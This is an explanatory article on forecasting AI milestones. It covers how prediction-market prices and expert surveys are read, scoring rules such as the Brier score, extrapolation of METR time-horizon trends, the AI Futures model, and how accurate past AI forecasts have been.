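# Forecasting AI milestones, and what to do when a prediction market disagrees

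## What is a forecast of an AI milestone, and what does a market price mean?

An AI milestone is a stated capability or event whose arrival date people try to forecast, such as the first AI system that beats the best human forecasters, or the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means a system as capable as a person. A timeline is a probability distribution over that date. People often summarise it by its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Researchers publish timelines, survey organisers collect them from experts, and traders produce something similar on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event occurs. These forecasts often differ for what looks like the same milestone, and anyone who has already made one then has to decide whether to change it.

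Late in 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build an AI that could learn new knowledge as well as a person, according to The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets*. That means roughly 2030 to 2045. In January 2026 a contract on Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events, stood at 40% for OpenAI achieving AGI before 2030, according to a listing on Solflare, a crypto wallet that carries such contracts. Taken at face value, the traders put 40% on years before Sutskever's range begins. Traders on Manifold, a site that uses play money, put the even-odds date at 2036, which is well within his range.

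Some of this gap may exist because the numbers measure different things. The contract on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and a company can announce that early, late or never. But the gap could also reflect a real difference of opinion, and nobody can tell which without knowing what each number measures and how it was produced.

### "By when?" and "when?"

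A forecaster can give either the probability that a milestone will arrive by a fixed date or a probability distribution over arrival dates. If F(t) is the probability that the milestone has arrived by date t, a forecast for one date gives one point on the cumulative curve F. Forecasts for enough dates trace the curve, so together they carry the same information as the distribution.

An undated copy of the Kalshi listing gives three such points: 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Subtracting each figure from the next gives the probability for the period between them. Traders put 11 points on 2027 and 18 points on 2028 and 2029 together, which leaves 56 points for 2030 or later, or never. The probability can't fall as the date gets later, because an announcement made before 2027 was also made before 2028. If the later contract cost less than the earlier one, a trader could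 buy the later one, sell the earlier one and, ignoring fees, be sure not to lose money.

The same three points also imply a yearly rate. The chance of an announcement during 2027, given none before, is 11/85, or about 13%. For 2028 and 2029 together, it is 18/74, or 24%, which is again about 13% a year. If that rate continued, the curve would cross 50% in the second half of 2030, which would be the implied median. That median is an extrapolation, because these contracts stop at the end of 2029 and no trader has staked money on the later part of the curve.

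Converting a forecast of when a milestone will happen into the probability that it happens by a given date requires a distribution, or at least an interval with a probability attached. According to an analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasters, suggested in October 2025 that AI might overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. If the interval leaves equal tails, the probability that AI overtakes them is about 2.5% by December 2025 and 97.5% by January 2028.

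Sutskever gave no probability for his range of "5 to 20 years", so the size of his disagreement with the market depends on how we interpret it. If he meant that the range had an 80% chance of containing the date, with equal chances of the date falling before or after it, he gave about 10% to arrival before 2030, against the market's 40%. If he meant a 50% chance, he gave 25%, and the disagreement is half as large.

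A milestone may never arrive, so F can level off below 100%. Some forecasters report a median that assumes the milestone will arrive, which is earlier than a median that counts "never" as a possible answer.

### Who produces the numbers

Kalshi and Polymarket are the two large real-money venues. Their users range from casual bettors to professionals with software. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported that a co-founder of one forecasting start-up turned US$35 into US$1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months with AI tools. Start-ups have a reason to promote such stories, but this one does show that people who are right earn cash, and in principle a lot of it. The published number comes from the prices at which people are willing to trade.

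Someone must also decide which bets won. At Kalshi, a staff member applies the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the predicted event happened. At Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA stake their coins and vote, and the losing voters forfeit coins to the winners. The January 2026 *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column, says that everyone tries to vote with the majority, and that the truth is normally the easiest answer for voters to converge on.

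Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. Users can write their own questions, so it has markets on many AI milestones that real-money markets don't cover. Participants gain play money and some standing among other users. An automated trader run by the site will take the other side of any bet, and it adjusts the price by formula after each one. On the Manifold question *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, one user moved the price from 23% to 15% with a bet of 500 units, half the 1,000 units the site was offering newcomers.

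Metaculus is a prediction poll, in which participants state probabilities rather than trade. Most participants are volunteers, but automated forecasters now compete too. The Straits Times reported that two AI systems took the top places in the Metaculus Cup in early September 2026. Accurate forecasters earn points, a place in the rankings and, in some tournaments, prize money. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus publishes the median of users' latest probabilities, weighted toward recent ones. For a question about a date, each user draws a probability distribution, and Metaculus merges these into one curve.

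Expert panels differ from polls mainly in that an organiser picks the members, either for their knowledge of AI or because they are superforecasters, people with high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The organiser asks all of them the same questions and reports the median and spread of their answers. Members may be paid for their time, but no one will earn much for correctly forecasting a milestone that is decades away.

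Individual modellers speak for themselves, and they stand to gain or lose reputation. Some fit a trend and extend it, others build a simulation, and others (Sutskever, judging by his remark) offer a judgement without showing a calculation. When a modeller publishes the working, critics can find the assumption that most affects the date and argue with it, which they can't do with a market price.

### Why 30 cents means 30%

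Suppose a contract pays $1 if a milestone arrives by a given date and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 30 cents. A trader who believes the probability is p expects it to pay p dollars on average, so the expected profit from buying is p − 0.30. Someone who believes 40% expects to make 10 cents per contract and buys. Someone who believes 20% sells, or pays 70 cents for the opposite "No" contract, which they value at 80 cents. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. The price settles when traders see no more profit worth pursuing in either direction, and people read that price as the market's probability. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) uses this reading when it describes a price of 14 cents as a 14% chance.

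The reading relies on several assumptions:

- Traders care about expected profit and are neither averse to risk nor using the contract as insurance or entertainment.
- A dollar is worth as much to them if the event happens as if it does not.
- Fees, and the interest lost while money sits in the contract, are too small to matter.
- Informed people take part, with enough money to correct a wrong price.
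- Traders expect the venue to settle the contract correctly and to pay.

"The price" is also a small simplification, because buyers and sellers of a contract get different prices. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offers contracts on the stock-market value of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, when it goes public. A buyer could get "Yes" on the range from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion for 68.3 cents, or "No" for 37.3 cents. One "Yes" and one "No" together always pay $1, so buying "No" at 37.3 cents amounts to selling "Yes" at 62.7 cents. Polymarket displayed the midpoint of 62.7 and 68.3, which is 65.5%, but nobody could trade at that price. A forecaster who thinks the true figure is 64% doesn't really disagree with this market, because neither bet would be profitable.

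### Keeping score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. You can measure it by grouping forecasts by stated probability, comparing each group's probability with the share that came true, and averaging the gaps. This takes many forecasts, because a single 70% forecast is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

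The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is never above 0, and closer to 0 is better.

In a made-up example, three people forecast whether a laboratory will release its next large model by June, whether an AI system will pass a certain benchmark by September, and whether a company will announce AGI by December. The first two events happen and the third does not.

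| Forecaster | Release (happened) | Benchmark (happened) | AGI announced (did not) | Mean Brier score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 60% | 10% | 0.070 | −0.280 |
| Ben | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.222 | −0.637 |
| Carla | 95% | 95% | 90% | 0.272 | −0.802 |

Ana's Brier score is (0.2² + 0.4² + 0.1²)/3 = 0.070. Her log score is (ln 0.8 + ln 0.6 + ln 0.9)/3 = −0.280. The last term uses 0.9 because she gave a 90% probability to no announcement. Someone who says 50% every time would score 0.25 and −0.693, and Carla does worse than that even though she did very well on two questions.

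The two scores differ on confident errors. If Carla had said 99% on the AGI question instead of 90%, her Brier penalty would have risen from 0.81 to 0.98, while her log score would have doubled in size, from −2.30 to −4.61. At 100%, her log score would have been minus infinity. People who forecast rare and extreme events tend to care about this difference because the Brier score is almost the same for 1% and 0.01%.

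Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. If Ana believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected Brier penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the penalty is smallest when p = q. Her expected log score is also best at p = q.

Ben said two-thirds three times, and two of the three events happened, so his calibration is perfect. But his forecasts don't help anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones, because he gave a routine product release and the announcement of AGI the same probability. The Brier score accounts for this because it equals miscalibration, minus the forecaster's success in telling likely events from unlikely ones, plus a term for how mixed the outcomes were. Ben has zero for the first two terms, so his whole score of 0.222 comes from the third, 2/3 × 1/3. A forecaster can build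 up a good calibration record this way by giving every AI question the historical average rate, but that record would be no reason to trust their date for AGI.

### How much money is on AI milestones

Real-money prediction markets are now very large, but almost none of the money is bet on AI milestones. According to Fortune, people bet $5.7 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket on the World Cup final in July 2026. In January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. A couple of months later, the Asterisk analysis found that sport made up roughly 90% of Kalshi, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together made up over 80% of Polymarket.

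Its author runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and so competes with these markets, but the analysis gives concrete counts for January 2024 to early March 2026. Markets on risks such as wars and bank failures, on economic indicators, on policy and on leaders' promises came to about $6.6 billion. For AI, the analysis has "some dozens" of markets, with $25 million on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date. Exchanges can list far more contracts than that. *Trading On Tomorrow* (2026), by Katten and NERA, counted 1,198,210 on one leading platform between October 2020 and May 2026.

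Most of that $25 million isn't usefully about milestones either. Someone tops the leaderboard on every date, however much or little AI has advanced, so a price on who leads gives a forecaster almost no information about when a capability will arrive. Traders also like to bet on corporate events. *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Polymarket's contract on the timing of Anthropic's IPO had drawn $6 million as of October 28, 2026.

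The AGI contracts are much smaller. Struct's trading-data page *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025* lists $358,000 in volume and 1,000 traders for Polymarket's expired 2025 contract. Struct's page for the successor contract, *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027*, lists $78,000 and 504 traders as of about June 2026. Volume here means total dollars traded, so it counts the same money again each time somebody resells.

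| Question | Venue | Volume | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Cup final | Kalshi and Polymarket | $5.7 billion | July 2026 | Fortune |
| US government shutdown | Kalshi and Polymarket | $288 million | March 2026 | Asterisk |
| Timing of Anthropic's flotation | Polymarket | $6 million | October 2026 | The Korea Times |
| Anthropic has the best model at the end of June | Polymarket | $1.82 million | June 2026 | Struct |
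| Number of Elon Musk's tweets in one week | Polymarket | $686,000 | January 2026 | Astral Codex Ten |
| When OpenAI achieves AGI | Kalshi | $507,000 | January 2026 | Solflare |
| OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | Polymarket | $358,000 | after expiry | Struct |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket | $78,000 | June 2026 | Struct |

Traders had put about $943,000 in total on the three AGI contracts, roughly half of what they had put on Anthropic leading a ranking at the end of one month. Polymarket attributed the odds on its 2026 contract to "a deep pool of market participants" when the contract's total volume was $68,600. By about June, the contract had $9,139 available for trading.

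All of these AGI prices and volumes also predate September 3, 2026. On that day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the company's GPT-6 Astra model by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" and added that he personally thought so too: "I do think we're there", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). A statement like that could matter more than any benchmark result for a contract that pays out on an announcement by OpenAI or its official representative.

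## How can a forecaster date a milestone when no useful market exists?

Most AI milestones have no contract, and the AGI contracts that do exist pay out based on what a company announces. To date anything else, forecasters usually extend a trend in some measurement, assume a constant chance of arrival each year, or split the milestone into steps and forecast each step.

### Extending a trend

A trend forecast needs a measurement that grows fairly steadily, its value today, the value that counts as reaching the milestone, and a growth rate. If the measurement doubles every D months, then

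months to wait = D × log₂(target ÷ current value).

AI forecasters rely heavily on the time horizon, a measurement introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. This length describes the task's difficulty, and AI models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

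METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its hundred-odd tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve. For a task that takes a person L hours, the curve is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h ÷ L),

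where p is the model's chance of success, h is its 50% horizon, and b describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is the log odds of success. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for L gives the 80% horizon, which is always shorter than the 50% one.

These figures are averages over a varied set of tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

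Extending the trend assumes that growth continues at the same rate, but forecasters disagree about what that rate is. METR's older estimate was a doubling every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 figures, put growth at about 10 times a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. It also predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the fast rate may not apply to a milestone in law or management.

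The method also assumes that equal steps on the chart are equal steps in capability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has this property. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found an example in METR's data, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the forecaster's growth rate comes partly from models that were crossing the easy range, it is too fast for projecting progress beyond that range.

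### From three hours to eight

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, the longest so far. If the milestone is an 80% horizon of 8 hours, about one working day, reaching it takes log₂(8 ÷ 3.1), or 1.37, doublings. That would take 5.5 months with a 4-month doubling time, until late October 2026, or 9.6 months with a 7-month doubling time, until late February 2027.

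The four-month range between the two dates is far too narrow because it covers only uncertainty about which of two past growth rates will continue. Growth could also slow to a rate not seen before. If doublings took 14 months, the wait would be 19 months.

The starting point is uncertain too. The best 80% horizon had been 1.5 hours on April 20, so Mythos Preview more than doubled the record in one step. If a model lands above the trend, a forecaster who extrapolates from it counts some of the growth twice. If half of that jump (in doublings) was above trend, the trend was at about 2.2 hours in May, which adds two months to the wait at the faster rate.

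Measurement also takes time. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some entirely. Its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A forecaster who predicts one publication date from another has already included the normal delay, so the forecast needs a later date only if the delay is unusually long.

An unusually long delay was quite likely, because METR was running out of hard tasks. When it added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An 80% horizon of 8 hours is below that limit, but the same model's 50% horizon could well be above it, and METR reads both from the same curve. Once a model passes nearly every task in the suite, its horizon depends on a handful of the longest tasks. New long tasks are slow to make, because timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes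 3,200 hours of skilled work.

The table turns these worries into a probability distribution. The weights are invented for illustration. They come from giving 45%, 35% and 20% to the three doubling times, giving a 25% chance to a six-month delay for new tasks, and reserving 10% for everything else.

| Doubling time after May 2026 | Delay for new tasks | Months from May 8 | Arrival | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
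| 4 months | None | 5.5 | October 2026 | 30% |
| 7 months | None | 9.6 | February 2027 | 24% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 11.5 | April 2027 | 10% |
| 7 months | 6 months | 15.6 | August 2027 | 8% |
| 14 months | None | 19.1 | December 2027 | 14% |
| 14 months | 6 months | 25.1 | June 2028 | 4% |
| Anything else, such as a pause in AI development | | | Later or never | 10% |

Adding the probabilities from the top gives 30% by the end of 2026, 54% by the end of February 2027 and 86% by the end of 2027. A real forecast would spread the probability more smoothly, but this crude version still shows how widening the range of dates moves the median. The faster trend alone pointed to October 2026, and the median is now four months later because nearly all the ways the forecast could be wrong would make the milestone arrive later.

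### What a panel expected, and what METR published next

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about the same milestone between April 20 and May 11, 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave even odds of reaching it in 2030 or earlier, the median superforecaster in 2028 or earlier, and the median member of the public in 2037 or earlier. The survey also asked when AGI will arrive, but that question uses a far more demanding definition.

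Most of the survey period came before METR published the Mythos Preview score, so the panelists were told the record was 1.5 hours. This explains only a little of the gap, because extrapolating from 1.5 hours with the two doubling times still gives dates between February and September 2027, earlier than either the experts or the superforecasters predicted.

The panel also forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026, with medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December implies a doubling time of about 7 months, which matches METR's older trend. But the experts allowed at least three years for the next 1.23 doublings, from 3.4 hours to 8, which implies a doubling time of about two and a half years or more. The superforecasters' forecasts imply 10 to 20 months.

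Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent, so the apparent slowdown may only reflect how people answer surveys. If the experts did expect such a sharp slowdown, their forecast depends almost entirely on its cause, and a forecaster should find out what they thought the cause was before using their date. Their short-run forecast soon looked too low, because Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours when the survey closed, with more than seven months of 2026 left.

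METR published its next large set of results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an account from MIT Technology Review. METR added tasks far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

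The longer tasks fix the suite, but they also change how the horizon is measured midway through the forecast. Anyone scoring the May forecast now has to check whether Mythos Preview still has a horizon of 3.1 hours on the new tasks. If it doesn't, the forecast's figure of 1.37 doublings to reach 8 hours is wrong for the new tasks, which decide the outcome.

Company data give a much later date for a similar-sounding milestone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours, the success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, the month when the faster METR trend would have reached 80% at 8 hours. If the log odds keep rising at that rate, success will reach 80% in about September 2027. Two points are a poor basis for a trend, and OpenAI's mix of tasks may have changed.

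In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. METR partly agrees with the first point, having found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that its own tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Whether the gap is growing is harder to settle, because OpenAI's success rates have risen quickly too.

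### Assuming a constant yearly chance

When there is no trend to extend, a forecaster can ask how often events of this kind happen. If the chance of arrival is h in every year that the milestone is still outstanding, then the probability of arrival within t years is

F(t) = 1 − (1 − h)^t,

and the median wait is ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − h). At 13% a year, the rate implied by Kalshi's AGI contracts, the median is 5 years.

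It is hard to estimate h for something that has never happened. One traditional method is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of happening next year after n years without it. Counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, there have been 70 years without AGI, so the chance for next year is 1.4%. That chance falls with each further year without AGI, and the median wait is 71 years. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the chance is 6.3% and the median wait is 15 years. The rule doesn't determine which start date is right, and neither calculation uses any evidence about how good AI has become.

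Assuming a constant monthly chance also doesn't suit a capability that builds up over time. A 3-hour horizon is much less likely to become an 8-hour horizon next month than in the tenth month from now. The method suits events that depend on somebody's decision, such as a product release, a publication or an announcement, where the chance is fairly similar from one month to the next.

A base rate can mislead a forecaster who ignores recent news. Between March 6, 2025 and May 8, 2026, METR added models to its tracker on 15 dates, or about once every 31 days. On May 8, a forecaster using only that rate would have put the chance of another update within 97 days at about 96%. But on August 13, 97 days later, METR's log of updates still ended at May 8. The likely reason is a shortage of long tasks, which METR had announced on May 8.

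### Splitting a milestone into steps

Decomposition replaces one hard question with several easier ones. If a milestone needs steps A, B and C, then

P(all three) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Many decompositions go wrong because the forecaster doesn't estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. Five steps at 80% each multiply to 33%. But if the first step succeeds, that is often a sign that the others will too, because they depend on the same computing power and researchers. If the later steps each rise to 95% once the earlier ones have succeeded, the answer is 65%. A forecaster who forgets this can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps.

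A forecast will be too early if it leaves out a necessary step, and too late if it leaves out another route to the same milestone. The median date for a milestone can also be later than the median for any of its steps. If a milestone needs two independent steps, each with a median of 2028, the chance that both are done by then is only 25%.

### The AI Futures model

The fullest public decomposition is the AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the model's central milestone, the automated coder, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

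The model's inputs are growth in computing power, the supply of human researchers, improvements in software, and the extent to which AI already speeds up the work. It combines computing power and software into "effective compute", the amount of training that would have been needed without the better software. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster still. The model runs this loop many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the spread of arrival dates is the forecast.

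The loop needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires, which nobody can measure directly. The authors estimate it in three ways and average the results, using weights that each author chooses.

**Time horizon.** The forecaster picks the time horizon that an automated coder would need, then works out the corresponding effective compute. Nobody knows the right horizon. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, cut his requirement from 3 years at 80% success to 1 year because one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With his 4-month doubling time, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

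His other assumptions matter more. If a year is 2,000 working hours, steady doubling every 4 months from 1.5 hours reaches one year in about September 2029. His April median was mid 2028, presumably because parts of the model make the doublings speed up. The authors say people disagree most about that assumption.

**Coding uplift** is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the extrapolation uses uplift minus 1. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that uplift would be 20 at the automated coder milestone. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19 ÷ 1), or about 4.25 doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

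The result depends heavily on an uplift that nobody has measured well. METR's study of developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimate their own uplift at 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by a year, to May 2029. After some corrections, the staff surveys imply a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would make the date late 2027 instead. Kokotajlo's estimate of 5 months is longer partly because he deferred to two researchers he respects.

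The leading AI company's yearly revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A forecaster can extend that relationship and guess what the company would be earning when it first has an automated coder. Revenue is easier to check than uplift because companies publish it, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power goes to customers.

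Kokotajlo noted in August that the three methods gave him nearly the same date, and took this as a reason for more confidence. The methods are less independent than that suggests, because they run through the same simulation, one person chose the inputs for all three, and the authors concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. The authors also adjust the output by hand. One of them, Brendan Halstead, cut the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%, because the model's forecast seemed too certain.

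Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid 2030. They cited a faster doubling time, new METR results and the growing use of coding agents. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracked named forecasters and found that most who revised their forecasts during 2025 chose later dates, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 chose earlier ones.

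The biggest shift came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. This milestone is harder than the automated coder. It is reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

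They moved mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

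Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That is far better access than outsiders usually get. But METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. A forecaster outside the company who adopts METR's conclusion therefore can't check it.

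The new calculations also differ by more than a year. Keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027, while extending the speed-ups reported by staff gives mid-2028. The February date comes from the far tail of a model that had assigned the present situation a very low probability, and the authors reached no firm conclusion about what was wrong with it. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He also complained that people were reacting to news they should have expected from what the companies had been saying for months.

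### How good is the evidence underneath?

All these forecasts draw on a small public record. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast based on that record but became an audit of it, covering 62 AI systems and 144 dated events up to August 12, 2026. Costa chose the systems by hand, so the percentages describe that sample and not the whole field. Some of the problems the audit found should make a forecaster less certain, and others shift the date in one direction.

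Changing the version of a benchmark can bias a trend. When METR (2026) moved to version 1.1 of its task suite, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. Costa compared the two versions on seven models and found that one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A 7-month doubling time on the old scale therefore becomes 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the AI.

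Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the faster trend on the new version as one reason for shortening their doubling times in April. They had been using 5.5 months. Dividing that by 1.2 gives about 4.6, and Lifland moved to 4.5. The match may be a coincidence, because the ratio of 1.2 is estimated from only seven models and has a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. The new version may also be more accurate, which would mean the old trend was too slow. Either way, joining old scores to new ones makes AI progress seem to speed up. Using only one version avoids this but leaves fewer models, which widens the forecast's range.

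A model's score can change with the tools, prompt, computing budget and scoring method used in a test. If these vary haphazardly between tests, they add noise, and the forecaster should widen the range of dates. If testers give each new generation of models a larger computing budget, part of the trend comes from the extra computing, and extending that trend will give too early a date for reaching the milestone on a fixed budget.

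Relying on a few sources mostly makes published ranges too narrow. METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, or 73%. The record is so concentrated that its effective number of sources is below two. METR's 52 results share the same tasks and human timings, so they can all be wrong together, and the usual margin of error doesn't account for that.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much METR's results depend on its human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error largely cancels for a milestone defined on METR's own scale, because it affects both the starting point and the target. If the milestone is a real day of expert work, the error shifts the date by nearly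 five months at the 4-month doubling time. METR counts only successful human attempts. Including the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring the date for a real day of expert work forward by about two months.

Missing data are the hardest problem to correct. Costa found both a training-compute estimate and a METR horizon for only seven of the 62 systems. In his sample, 19 of the 27 closed systems have no compute estimate, and none of the 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, has a METR horizon. METR's tracker lists several open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1, so the true overlap may be somewhat larger. Even so, a forecast that links compute to capability, as the AI Futures Model does, can draw on very few public systems with both measurements. The gaps come partly from companies' decisions about what to disclose, so the seven systems may be unrepresentative,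 and nobody outside the companies can tell whether that makes the resulting dates too early or too late.

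## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but well over a hundred shorter-term forecasts about AI have come due. Most were made between six months and three years ahead and predicted a benchmark score, a company's revenue or the date of a specified achievement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, describes forecasts that "consistently underestimate near-term progress", which is mostly true of benchmark scores but much less true of anything else. Forecasters therefore can't assume that moving a timeline earlier will improve it.

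### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

Much of the evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI progress goes back to Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor. In 2021 he commissioned forecasters on Hypermind, a crowd-forecasting platform, to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. For MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, they predicted 12.7% by mid-2022, but the actual score was 50.3%.

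In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. MATH reached 69.6%, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, reached 86.4%. Both results were near the middle of his predicted distributions, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. He ranked Metaculus's forecasts slightly above his own, while Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low, although all the forecasters had access to the same papers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the same ranking.

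*The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. In 2022, Steinhardt had that impression from informal conversations. He dropped it a year later, after comparing written forecasts in which experts looked better than superforecasters. He guessed that the experts had taken more care over a formal forecast with a small financial incentive.

Those written forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and experts worked through four stages over four months, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last changes on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What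 did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to what happened on four AI questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

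The superforecasters were probably too cautious about AI, but the evidence that the experts were too cautious is weak, since even a well-calibrated group sometimes gives low probabilities to what happens. Suppose each figure is the probability a group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. Over many such questions, a well-calibrated group would average about 50%. On four independent questions, it would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about once in 1,000 times, and 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about once in 25. But these four questions weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. If the questions were so closely linked that they amounted to one, the chances would be about 10% and 25%.

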